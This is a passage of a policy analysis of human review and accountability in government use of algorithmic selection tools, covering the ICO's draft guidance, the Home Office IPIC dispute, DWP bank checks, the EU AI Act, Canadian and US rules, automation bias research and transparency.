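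The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and the law firm Burges Salmon gives 29 May as the closing date for comments. The guidance was still a draft in June. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the final version will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

The chapter *What is ADM?* (2026) in the ICO's draft tells organisations to consider the decision, its effect and the human involvement together. An organisation that treats the wrong moment as "the decision" may find a person involved there and miss the earlier point at which software determined the outcome. Agencies talk about selection tools in much this way, nearly always pointing to the official at the end of the process.

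The same chapter gives the example of a hospital that uses software to sort incoming patients by urgency. The ICO treats this as automated decision-making if no person is meaningfully involved, even though the software only ranks patients and a doctor will eventually treat them. A worklist of benefit claims works in much the same way, but a low ranking spares a claimant a review, whereas a patient may get worse while waiting. The example is a response to the objection that a ranking is not a decision, though an agency could still argue that its own ranking does not affect anyone enough for the rules to apply.

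Wiggin, another law firm, reports that the draft also gives "decision" an expansive meaning, and Slaughter and May reports that it requires human involvement to be active and not tokenistic. According to Inside Privacy, when the ICO looked at recruitment, it found that many employers described their software as decision support although there was often no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's (2026) assessment of the draft's likely impact also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. None of this evidence comes from government enforcement, but an agency's description of its own tool doesn't settle whether the law treats the tool's recommendations as decisions.

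### The legal dispute over IPIC

The Home Office says that IPIC, which recommends people for immigration enforcement, makes no automated decisions. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) accepted this, along with the department's statements that the tool "is not trained" and does no profiling. But the notice ruled only on what the department could keep secret, and it set aside the GDPR arguments as not directly relevant.

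Two of the reasons are weak. Whether a tool is trained makes no difference, since the ICO's 2026 draft says that a system can make automated decisions without AI or complex algorithms. According to Privacy International, the Home Office's internal data protection assessment accepts that IPIC involves profiling that could have legal or similarly significant effects. The department adds that any scores do not predict future behaviour, but the legal definition of profiling covers evaluating people as well as predicting their behaviour.

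Profiling alone does not break Article 22. A department can profile people and still leave the decision to an official, so the dispute is mostly about the quality of the official's review. In the complaint it made to the ICO in August 2025, the campaign group argues that this review is not meaningful and "may" therefore lead to unlawful decisions. Besides the screen's design, it makes these points:

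- The training materials tell caseworkers to check other databases but not what to look for or how to weigh it, although a lawful detention decision requires a careful balance of risk, vulnerability and the time that removal will take.
- People don't know that IPIC has recommended them for anything, so they can't respond.
- An evaluation of the pilot recorded an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier ways of working.
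- Caseworkers who rejected a recommendation chose "not listed" as their reason disproportionately often.

The missing chance to respond is probably the strongest of these, because it was one of the Amsterdam court's reasons in the Uber case. The acceptance rate is much weaker evidence. Caseworkers may have accepted more recommendations because the new ones were better, and the Home Office has not published how many were right. Caseworkers might have overused "not listed" out of laziness or because the list was poor, and the evaluation did recommend changing it.

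The Home Office's best reply is that accepting a recommendation starts a process in which officials must still apply the law. If an official later decides whether to detain a person, and properly weighs her health and the prospects of removal, IPIC has only put her name forward. The reply is weaker if that official treats the acceptance as proof that a colleague has already weighed these factors. Referrals to other bodies are perhaps closest to SCHUFA, because one organisation produces the result and another acts on it. Nobody has published how often DWP stops benefits after a Home Office referral, but if it did so in almost every case, the fact that DWP formally made the decision would offer little protection.

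The complaint is stronger on the tool for reviewing GPS tags. Privacy International applies SCHUFA to that tool's harm score, which effectively determined the type of device until the minimum period on the ankle tag was over. The group also points out that in the three months when the Home Office used the tool for every review, it ended monitoring altogether in only 0.9% of them, or about 16 of 1,768. That figure is harder to interpret, because the law requires the department to monitor most of these people, and a careful human reviewer might also have ended monitoring for only a few.

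The new law is not retroactive, so the ICO would presumably judge recommendations made before February 2026 under the old Article 22 and later ones under the new test. Privacy International thinks the tools fail both tests, partly because they use sensitive data.

The complaint has no known outcome yet. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the claims, but did not quote the regulator confirming this. At the end of May 2026, Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* still gave no result for the filing.

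The ICO has reprimanded the Home Office over a different system, the Helios border watchlist, whose users had no effective way during its first year to report wrong data. Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors* also quotes a spokesperson saying the regulator was "actively engaging" with the department on immigration. That engagement could include IPIC, but the reprimand mentions no finding about it. In reply to a separate Open Rights Group report that names IPIC, the Home Office repeated that AI does not replace human decisions, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*.

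### Matches from the banks

DWP's new power to have banks check benefit accounts raises the same question on a much larger scale. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* says the power has been available since December 2025, and that DWP can now also recover some debts directly from people's accounts without a court order. DWP told the committee it had put safeguards in place, but the MPs were not fully satisfied and asked for annual reports on how often the department uses the powers and with what effect. It remains unclear exactly what an official has to check before DWP acts on a match.

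The general test of meaningful human involvement applies in any case. Suppose a bank reports that a claimant has £17,000 in her account, above the £16,000 limit for Universal Credit. If DWP's software stopped her payment because of that report, that would almost certainly be a significant automated decision. The decision could still be lawful, but DWP would have to tell her about it, let her respond and provide a human who could reverse it. If an official first asked her about the money and learned that £5,000 of it belonged to her mother, the software would have made no decision about her entitlement.

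An official who compared £17,000 with £16,000 and clicked "stop" would be a harder case. She would have applied the rule correctly to the number on her screen. But if she had no duty to ask whose money it was, she would have done nothing the software could not do, and her involvement would probably not be meaningful.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates the tool instead of the decision. A system on its list of high-risk uses can come with duties such as testing and human oversight, even if an official always has the last word. The list covers some kinds of enforcement and leaves out others:

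| Field | On the high-risk list | Generally not on it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Judging whether people qualify for essential benefits, or whether to cut, stop or reclaim them | Tasks unrelated to anyone's eligibility |
| Policing | Assessing a person's risk of offending, or profiling people in criminal investigations | Forecasting where crime will occur |
| Migration | Assessing the risk a person poses on entry, or helping to examine asylum and visa applications | Checking travel documents |
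| Tax and customs | Profiling people in criminal investigations | Administrative work, such as choosing whom to audit |
| Inspections | Nothing specific | Choosing which firms to inspect |

It is debatable whether the list includes a tool that only chooses which benefit claims to review. An agency might say that the reviewer, not the tool, judges eligibility. A claimant might answer that the only reason to select her was a suspicion that she was ineligible. The claimant's reading seems closer to the purpose of the law, but no court has settled the point.

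A passage in the Act's preamble keeps tools that tax and customs authorities use in administrative proceedings out of the law enforcement category. An audit model like the IRS's would therefore probably not count as high-risk in Europe, even if it had the same racial gap. But the passage does not exempt everything a tax authority does. The Dutch tax administration paid out childcare benefits, so a model like the one it used to score parents could still be on the high-risk list as a benefits tool.

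The Act also exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only "a preparatory task" for an assessment. Software that turns scanned letters into searchable text could qualify. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exemption could not cover a model that scores claimants by their circumstances and behaviour, even if the model only prepares work for officials.

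The Act's definition of AI covers only systems that infer how to produce their output, and the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A tool like IPIC, which uses hand-written rules, would therefore probably fall outside the Act if an EU country used it, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply.

Predicting crime is the one enforcement use that the Act partly bans. Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. The ban does not stop police from using AI to support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. It also does not cover software like PredPol, which predicts where crime will happen rather than who will commit it, so it would not prevent the feedback loops that Lum and Isaac simulated.

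The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 for systems they already had in use. For at least the next year, someone flagged by a European agency must therefore rely on the GDPR, equality law and human rights law.

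### Canada's wide scope and America's narrower one

Canada's federal government took a simpler approach. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019 and last revised in 2025, defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The directive applies when a department uses such a system to make an administrative decision about someone or a related assessment. Because the definition includes tools that only assist, the rules apply even when an official makes the final decision. The immigration department, for example, has published an assessment under the directive for software that sorts visa applications before officers see them.

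The directive's scope is wide, but its requirements depend on how much harm a decision could do, so systems with little impact face few of them. At the two highest of its four impact levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive applies only to federal departments and does not cover national security systems.

In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a significant decision or action. The output does not have to be the only basis, so a tool can still be covered when an official signs off on the decision. But the agency has to judge how much the output mattered, which gives it more room to avoid the safeguards than a Canadian department has.

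Suppose Canada and the United States used the same model to choose which benefit claims to review. Canada's directive would probably apply, because the model assists officials with an assessment that leads to a decision. An American agency could argue that the principal basis for stopping a payment is the evidence its reviewer found, and that the model only selected the claim for review. The Department of Homeland Security's rating of its software for sorting ICE tips as not high-impact is consistent with this argument. A critic would reply that the model was the principal basis for the review itself, and the agency would then have to say whether a review is significant.

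The American test was in force in 2026. Agencies had until April of that year to apply the minimum safeguards to their high-impact systems or stop using them, unless they had a waiver. Both sets of rules are instructions from a government to its own departments. Unlike Article 22, they do not give a flagged person a right she can enforce in court.

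## Making an officer's review a real check

Most of the legal rules depend on whether an official's review is real, but they leave agencies to work out how to make it so. An officer reviewing a flagged case can correct the tool's mistakes only if she can find them and is free to act on what she finds.

### What a reviewer needs

In the earlier example, a tool flags a claimant for savings that belong to her mother. If the tool recommends suspending her payment, the officer needs the authority to reject that recommendation. An officer who can suspend the payment alone but needs a supervisor's approval to continue it has only part of that authority.

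The officer also needs evidence that did not come from the tool. If her screen shows only a risk score and a bank balance, she will probably agree with the flag, however careful she is. A letter or a call to the claimant could reveal whose money it is, but with seven minutes for each file, she would have to put the case on hold and wait for a reply. She will hesitate to do that if her manager counts only completed cases.

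Competence here means knowing the rule on money held for someone else and which facts the tool's data leave out. Finally, disagreeing with the tool must not count against the officer. If her manager questions officers who reject many recommendations but never those who accept them all, accepting is the safer choice. The agency has to meet all of these conditions, because an officer with unlimited time but no independent evidence still cannot find the mistake.

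Official policies only partly cover what makes an officer's review a real check. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Those seven suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the tool, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. None defines "meaningful" precisely, so an agency could plausibly claim to comply while giving staff two minutes per case.

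### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what human oversight of high-risk systems will have to involve once the postponed duties apply. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable those people to:

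- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other. They also see a mismatch, because Article 14 makes the provider responsible for addressing the bias, while the agency using the system controls many of its causes, such as workload. Article 26 requires that agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think a court could plausibly read the two articles together and extend the duty to the agency.

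If a provider tried to satisfy the awareness requirement with a warning in the manual, it would probably achieve little, judging by the flight simulator experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider should have to take measures that actually reduce the bias, because the article requires effective oversight. But a breach would be hard to prove, because one wrong decision does not show that an officer relied too much on the tool. An expert would have to examine many decisions or the conditions in which she made them. Time stamps in the log could help, since an officer who accepted the tool's output 40 times in ten minutes can't have read the files.

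Article 14 does not set a minimum time per case, a maximum workload or an accuracy standard for reviewers. Its most specific rule covers software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check if they consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

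An agency that meets all these requirements may still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. As Laux and Ruschemeier point out, the court in SCHUFA looked at how far the final decision depended on the score, and an officer who understands automation bias may still follow the score every time.

### Measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes

Some official guidance warns that a decision may count as fully automated if staff agree with the software too often. This gives agencies a reason to aim for an override rate that looks respectable, although an office that reviews cases carefully can have the same rate as one that doesn't.

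If a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong, an officer who rejects 50 at random will stop about 5 of the wrong ones, while a skilled officer who rejects the same number might stop 40.

| | No review | Random rejection | Skilled rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations stopped | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 45 | 10 |
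| Errors left | 100 | 140 | 70 |

The officer who rejects at random leaves more errors than there would be with no review at all.

An agency can tell these officers apart with fairly little work by having someone re-examine their rejections without knowing what they decided. About 40 of the skilled officer's 50 rejections would be justified, compared with about 5 of the other's. Re-examining 100 acceptances from each would reveal less, because about 6 of the skilled officer's would be wrong and about 10 of the other's, and chance could easily hide a gap that small. The agency still has to check acceptances to learn how many mistakes get through.

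The agency can also plant errors by adding cases to which it already knows the answer and attaching wrong recommendations to some of them. If it plants 20 wrong recommendations, the skilled officer should reject about eight and the random one about one. Skitka and colleagues measured automation bias in much the same way in the flight simulator, and Allegheny's false zeros were an accidental version of the test. Planting errors may also keep officers alert, because they know that some of the recommendations they see are wrong.

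The test takes more than two hours of staff time for 20 cases at seven minutes each. The planted cases have to be fictional or already closed, so that a mistake cannot hurt a real claimant, and must resemble the tool's real errors. The agency should also plant some correct recommendations, or officers could do well by rejecting everything that looks odd.

These methods assume that somebody knows the right answer. That is realistic when the question is whose savings are in an account, but much less so when an official must decide whether detaining someone is proportionate. An agency could still test the factual parts of such a decision. Ugale (2026) similarly argues in *Bias in the Loop* that pilots and audits of anti-fraud tools should examine how people use them as well as whether their models are accurate.

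### Making officers think before they agree

An agency can ask an officer to record her own judgement before she sees the score. She then has to read the file, and the agency learns what she would have decided without the score. But every case needs a full review, and people who have already made up their minds may ignore good advice, as the teams in Douglas County perhaps did.

This method is harder to use with a worklist, because the officer already knows the tool selected the case. For its advances model, DWP partly avoids this problem by hiding the score and mixing in some low-scoring requests.

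Researchers call this and other ways of making people think before they accept advice "cognitive forcing functions". *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared such designs with ordinary AI advice in an online experiment. The 199 participants were shown pictures of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something that tasted similar. They had help from a simulated AI, and its advice identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw the advice with an explanation, while others had to do something first, such as wait for the advice to appear.

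| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | Not applicable |
| Advice with an explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Advice with a forcing design | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions. Overall scores were almost the same with and without forcing, so forcing presumably also made people reject good advice slightly more often. That would be worthwhile for an agency if wrongly stopping a payment does much more harm than missing an overpayment.

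People who trusted the AI more, or said they would like to use it often, did worse when it was wrong. An agency that chooses a screen because its staff like it may therefore choose a bad one. The benefit also depended partly on whether people enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share who got both the ingredient and its best replacement right rose from 2% to 11% among those who do and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the second rise was not statistically significant.

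The participants were choosing food for about $2.50, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in a benefits office. A 30-second delay on each of 60 files a day would also take up half an hour of an officer's time, and she might read her email while she waits.

### Reasons, uncertainty, second reviewers and training

IPIC's caseworkers have to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, which gives them a small incentive to agree. An agency can remove that incentive by requiring a reason for both. Writing a reason should also send an officer back to the file, provided she has to mention something specific, such as the document that shows whose savings they are. A ready-made sentence like the one in the Home Office's tagging tool would not do this. Spending one minute writing a reason for each of 60 files a day takes an hour, so an agency might require reasons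 only before serious steps such as stopping a payment. Green lists written justifications for overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate, so the case for also requiring reasons for acceptance rests mostly on common sense.

A screen can also show how uncertain a score is, perhaps by giving a range, so that the officer relies less on uncertain scores. The 2026 admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues concerned this kind of uncertainty but did not test whether showing it helps, because each officer saw a single score from one of two models and did not know whether the other model disagreed.

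The more favourable score had no clear effect on admissions. The estimate was 0.42 percentage points, and the data rule out an effect much larger than one point. However, only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed were successful, so an effect of one point would have raised their chances by about a quarter. The officers may have ignored the score, or used it but treated small differences as unimportant, and the experiment does not show which.

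The setting also differs from enforcement because the university presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should focus, whereas a fraud flag is a kind of accusation. The experiment therefore does not establish whether a warning about uncertainty would help an enforcement officer.

Running two models could still be useful, because an agency could look more closely at cases on which they disagree. It would have to ignore small disagreements. The admissions models often disagreed, but they placed only about a fifth of applicants at least three tenths of the ranking apart. Too many warnings could also make officers dismiss sound recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that the AI Act's focus on automation bias will encourage providers to overstate their doubts to counter it.

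A second reviewer helps if she makes different mistakes from the first. If two officers are each as skilled as the one in the table of overrides, their mistakes are independent, and either can block a recommendation, they will stop about 64 of the 100 wrong recommendations and reject about 20 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 56 errors, compared with 70 with one officer. If both must agree to reject a recommendation, they will stop only about 16 of the wrong ones.

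Two officers reviewing the same case will rarely make fully independent mistakes. If both rely on the same misleading screen, the second review may add nothing. In Skitka's study, pairs of students missed about as many events as students flying alone. The second officer should therefore work without seeing the first one's answer, and ideally with other evidence. A second review roughly doubles the staff time, so it makes most sense before a decision that is hard to reverse.

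Training is cheaper, but it does not eliminate automation bias, according to research that Green cites. Explaining a tool's output doesn't reliably help either. In some studies, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training can probably do more to correct specific misunderstandings, such as the belief in Douglas County that the model used criminal records. An hour with the model's developers could have corrected that. An agency would have to repeat such training whenever it changed the model.

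### Green's case against relying on review

Green thinks most of this effort is misdirected. He argues that people are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, thought a facial recognition system's matches were right about three times as often as they were. If review does not work, requiring it makes things worse, because the requirement reassures the public and lets agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have to fix or abandon.

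Such rules also shift blame onto officers. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators, two of whom faced discipline, and said that the technology had not failed, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the software's suppliers more responsible than the officers. The officers still deserve some blame for arresting a man based on a match alone, but disciplining them did not make the system more reliable.

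Green finds that agencies also describe their tools in whatever way suits them. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for precision and objectivity, then called it a "second opinion" when people objected. He also criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which in 2016 let judges use a risk score in sentencing and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. If the score cannot change a sentence, Green says, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court's worries about its accuracy remain. This dilemma is less serious for a selection tool, because a flag can properly determine which file an officer opens and then be given no weight when she decides what the file shows.

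The EU court's ruling on passenger data is a harder case for both sides. The court upheld the scheme partly because staff reviewed each match. Green could call this a clear example of human review legitimising a poor tool. A defender could reply that the review had a clear effect, since most matches went no further.

Green does not want to remove people from these decisions, but he would require an agency to justify a tool in writing before adopting it for high-stakes ones. The agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable at all, since Green would ban some tools, such as police facial recognition, however accurate they became. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far open testing justifies trusting the tool. If people are to oversee the tool, the agency would have to provide evidence that they can, first from laboratory experiments on lay people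 and then from experiments on the kind of staff it employs. It would also need a plan to keep monitoring those who oversee the tool. Finally, it would publish its justification and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The main difficulty with Green's demand is that nobody asks officials to prove that they choose well without a tool. If a tool chooses better than they do, a long approval process prolongs the use of the worse method. Laboratory experiments may also be a poor guide to what happens in a busy office. A limited trial with real staff, like the one in Colorado, would give better evidence, and an agency could seek temporary approval for it. If such approval is allowed, the demand seems reasonable for any tool that can lead to someone losing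 their income or liberty.

### What a good reviewer can add

The best reply to Green is that reviewers sometimes know things that no model could. A model that uses records up to Tuesday cannot account for a letter that arrives on Wednesday. Allegheny's screeners had heard the calls, and Green acknowledges that they corrected many of the tool's errors. Lee and colleagues describe a trial of student advising at Georgia State University in which advisers plausibly used information from outside the algorithm to target an estimated two-thirds of their interventions.

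Green's objection is strongest when an agency asks officers to redo the tool's prediction. An officer has little chance of telling whether a 70% risk of fraud should be 50%, especially if the agency bought the tool because it predicts better than she does. But she can find out whether the account belongs to the claimant, whether the software matched the right person and whether a missed appointment fell during a hospital stay. An agency will probably get more from its reviewers by asking them factual questions like these than by asking whether they agree with the score.

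Laux and Ruschemeier also want to improve oversight through better organisation. They propose that the technical standards that will add detail to the AI Act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, and that both agencies and providers should be accountable for following it. The standards could include a checklist of known causes of automation bias and their remedies. They describe testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers will require anything so expensive for every high-risk system. They partly agree with Green, who also wants evidence that oversight works but would require it before an agency adopts the tool.

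An agency also needs auditors to check the reviewers, because an auditor with the logs can spot unequal treatment that an officer who sees one file at a time would miss. Auditors need statistical skill more than casework experience, and should not report to the manager whose targets depend on the tool. Rotating them would make them less likely to grow too close to the team, although each new auditor would have to learn the system.

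### The cases that never reach the desk

Even a perfect reviewer can correct only the cases she receives. In the earlier example of an agency with 10,000 cases, she could penalise all 100 violators on her worklist and clear everyone else on it, but she could not tell whether the 400 violators the tool missed came mostly from one group, such as landlords or people with good accountants.

Planted errors and second reviewers do not help find cases the tool missed, because both start from the worklist. An agency could let officers add cases, but they would add only those they happened to hear about, and their prejudices would affect the choice. Allegheny puts every call before an officer, but an agency with millions of claims cannot do the same. It would have to check a random sample of the claims its tool did not flag, and only its managers can set aside the staff for that.

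## Holding the agency to account for whom it selects

A DWP review agent who does about one review per working day sees a little over 200 claims a year. If the department's selection method picked foreign nationals twice as often as other claimants, she couldn't tell, because she never sees the claims it didn't select. Claimants can't expose the pattern either. Someone whose payment was correct knows only that DWP checked her, and she has no decision to appeal. So somebody above the officer has to compare the people an agency selects with the people it doesn't.

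### Six checks on a selection tool

Governments can use six main instruments for this. Here is one working rule for each, from the Canadian, British, American or EU rules on AI:

| Instrument | A working rule |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Canada: a department answers a questionnaire about the system's likely effects before launch and publishes the result |
| Public register | UK: a department publishes a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public |
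| Trial | US: an agency tests high-impact AI before relying on it |
| Published results | Canada: a department publishes information on how effective and efficient its system is |
| Independent audit | US: someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it |
| Suspension | EU: an agency with reason to think a high-risk system endangers people's rights stops using it and tells the regulator |

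These rules cover only some systems, and an agency often decides for itself whether its tool is covered, as DHS did with ICE's software for sorting tips.

An impact assessment is most useful before launch, when it is still easy to drop the tool. DWP first analysed the fairness of its advances model nearly two years after it started using the model. Even an early assessment is only a forecast, and the bias in Amsterdam's model reversed during the pilot. It would help if agencies recorded the hit rate and the differences between groups that they expected, so that others could compare these with the results.

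Britain's register began in 2021 and became compulsory for departments in 2024, through policy rather than law. Trendall counted 125 records in April 2026, all but nine of them published since the start of 2025. In its record for the advances model, DWP withheld details from 17 fields, including how much data the model uses and how the department shares it. If a department wrongly refuses a freedom of information request, the requester can complain to the regulator. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project points out that nobody can do this when a department withholds details from the register, even though it relies on the same legal exemptions.

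Other registers depend even more on what agencies choose to declare. *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme), calls the national algorithm register incomplete because public bodies register and classify their tools voluntarily. New York City requires yearly reports. In the city Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025), 13 agencies list 55 tools for 2024 and all the others list none. Many of the others probably had no tools to report, but a reader cannot tell which agencies left tools out.

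A trial can lead an agency to reject a tool that had seemed promising. In 2016, California began testing a tool to identify the most urgent calls about child abuse, and dropped it after a three-year pilot. A state report concluded that it would not make children safer and could increase racial bias, according to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025). Los Angeles County ran its own pilot, said it had found no increase in racial bias, and adopted its tool permanently. The American rule does not prescribe a comparison with random selection or with the agency's existing method, but without one an agency cannot tell whether the tool is better than what it would replace.

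To judge a tool in use, outsiders need to know how many cases it scored and flagged, how its hit rate compares with that of a random sample, and what share of compliant people it flagged in each group. DWP has published ratios for some groups but not the hit rate. New York's Administration for Children's Services (ACS), which investigates child abuse and neglect, audited its own risk model and found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", according to the news site Defector. The city's public entry on the model does not mention this.

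That audit was internal, which is roughly what the American rule requires. Colleagues who did not build a tool may understand it well, but they often answer to managers who want it to work. Outside auditors can more easily criticise the whole arrangement. Vice reported that New York's state comptroller found in 2023 that city agencies had to report some uses of AI each year but had no rules or guidance on how to use it.

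None of these checks has much force unless a bad result can stop the tool. Journalists published evidence of bias in the Swedish social insurance agency's model in 2024, and the agency suspended it in November 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026). DWP admitted in July 2025 that its advances model was not working as well as expected, and promised to retrain it. Trendall reported in April 2026 that the department was still using it. Switching it off would have had drawbacks too, but a department that judges its own tool has an obvious reason to keep it running. One remedy is to set a limit before launch. For example, the agency could commit to switching the tool off if compliant people in one group are twice as likely to be checked as those in another, and to keeping it off until somebody outside the team approves its return.

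### New York's case for lighter oversight

ACS conducts about 50,000 investigations a year, but its quality assurance unit has the staff to review only 3,000. Since May 2018 it has used a model to choose which. Ten days into an investigation, the model estimates each child's chance of suffering physical or sexual abuse that investigators confirm within two years. The investigation gets the score of the child with the highest risk, and the unit reviews the investigations with the highest scores.

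Defector paraphrases ACS as arguing that its algorithms need no public oversight because they only prioritise cases for staff. In its entry in the city's report, the agency makes the narrower claim that the model supports only the choice of investigations to review, and that neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores.

The argument has some merit, because ACS was already investigating every family on the list and a second look might catch a caseworker's mistake. A caseworker who cannot see the score also cannot think worse of a particular parent because of it, although she may guess why the unit picked the case. A hearing before each review would be excessive.

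A review can change the investigation as well as the paperwork, which matters to a parent who fears losing her child. The unit looks for gaps in documentation or practice, and according to New York City's report for 2021, the field office must explain how it has dealt with them. The Markup reported that a senior specialist can direct investigators to take steps they might otherwise have skipped, such as interviewing relatives or consulting the agency's lawyers.

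The Markup also obtained the agency's audit. The model uses 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the caretaker's mental health, and the number and length of calls about the child. It does not use race, but according to the audit, geography may be a partial proxy for it. The audit describes the model's predictions about the selected cases as "more likely to be incorrect than correct". This is normal when a model predicts something rare. The model did better on past cases than the agency's older criteria, such as whether the child was under one.

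ACS has never studied whether the extra review helps or harms families, which is the most important question. Its spokesperson, Marisa Kaufman, said that an experiment to find out was not feasible, but that seems too pessimistic. Investigations just above and below the cut-off are nearly alike, so ACS could give a random half of them the extra review and compare the outcomes of the two groups. Severe harm is probably too rare to show a difference in a single year, but extra interviews and referrals to services should be common enough to measure.

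Until ACS has such evidence, the claim that the tool "only prioritises" supports fewer formalities in each case, but not less oversight of the tool. A parent who can contest a child's removal in court has no way to contest her place on a list she has never heard of. Ranking can also decide who gets help. Another ACS model ranks families by their risk of homelessness to help the agency offer 100 housing vouchers, and the families ranked near the bottom of that list have the most reason to complain.

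### Telling people why the agency chose them

ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model flags a case. Nila Natarajan, whose organisation defends parents in New York's family court, told The Markup that the documents her side receives contain no hint of such a tool. Selman argues that people should know if a tool has played any part in a decision about them, because otherwise they cannot use their rights. The EU's AI Act will generally require agencies to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, with separate rules for police.

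How much an agency can safely reveal depends on when it does so:

| When | What the agency could say | What the person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | That software helps choose cases, and what kinds of data it uses | Correct her records |
| When a check begins | Whether a score, a data mismatch or chance led to her selection | Explain the mismatch |
| When the check ends | The main reasons for the selection, and whether the flag stays on file | Dispute the data and ask the agency to delete the flag |

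An agency may have good reason to say little when a check begins. A fraudster might destroy records, and a violent parent might coach a child. These reasons mostly disappear once the agency has cleared someone, so it should be able to tell her the most then. It is too late for her to avoid that check, but the information may help her prevent another.

One mother told The Markup that ACS had investigated her in 2021 and again a year later, and found nothing either time. She blamed the first report on an ex-boyfriend and the second on a business partner. The ACS model counts calls about a child, so malicious reports could raise a family's score. A parent who knew this could ask the agency to disregard those reports. The Digital Fairness Act, a New York State bill, would give people notice of automated tools and a right to contest the decisions. It would also require a civil rights audit before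 an agency used such a tool.

However, individual explanations will not reveal discrimination. If DWP tells a claimant that it selected her because of a short address history, that may be true, but newcomers may still be selected for this reason far more often than anyone else. To show this, she would need figures for the whole group and a regulator or court willing to look beyond her own case.

### Would disclosure help people cheat?

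The Home Office refused to tell Privacy International even which kinds of action IPIC recommends, arguing that migrants would submit false information to get a better result. Privacy International replies in *Automating the hostile environment* that naming the kind of recommendation does not reveal how the tool arrives at it. The group got information about how the tool works only after a year of requests and a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office, which ruled on the department's secrecy in 2024, and the conditions in IPIC's rules are still secret.

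Under British freedom of information law, a department can withhold information if disclosure would be likely to harm law enforcement or immigration control, unless the public interest favours disclosure anyway. The risk differs a great deal between a tool's thresholds, factors and aggregate results, so the Information Commissioner's Office can accept that publishing one part would help people evade the tool and still order the department to release the rest.

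An agency can reasonably keep its thresholds secret, because they are the details most useful to someone trying to cheat. If a tax office announces that it checks expense claims above £5,000, it will receive many claims just below that amount.

The risk of disclosing the factors an agency uses to select people depends on whether people can change those factors and what happens when they do. A claimant can't become younger to avoid a flag but can invent a previous address. Sometimes the agency wants the change, as when a builder learns that inspectors look for missing guard rails and makes his site safer by installing them. An agency could usually name broad categories, such as income or past claims, without publishing the exact fields or their weights.

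Aggregate results reveal the least about how to avoid selection, though they can still help fraudsters. DWP's figures show that its model referred people who reported an illness about a third as often as others, so a fraudster might falsely report one. An overall hit rate doesn't show who is less likely to be selected, so fear of gaming is a poor reason to withhold it.

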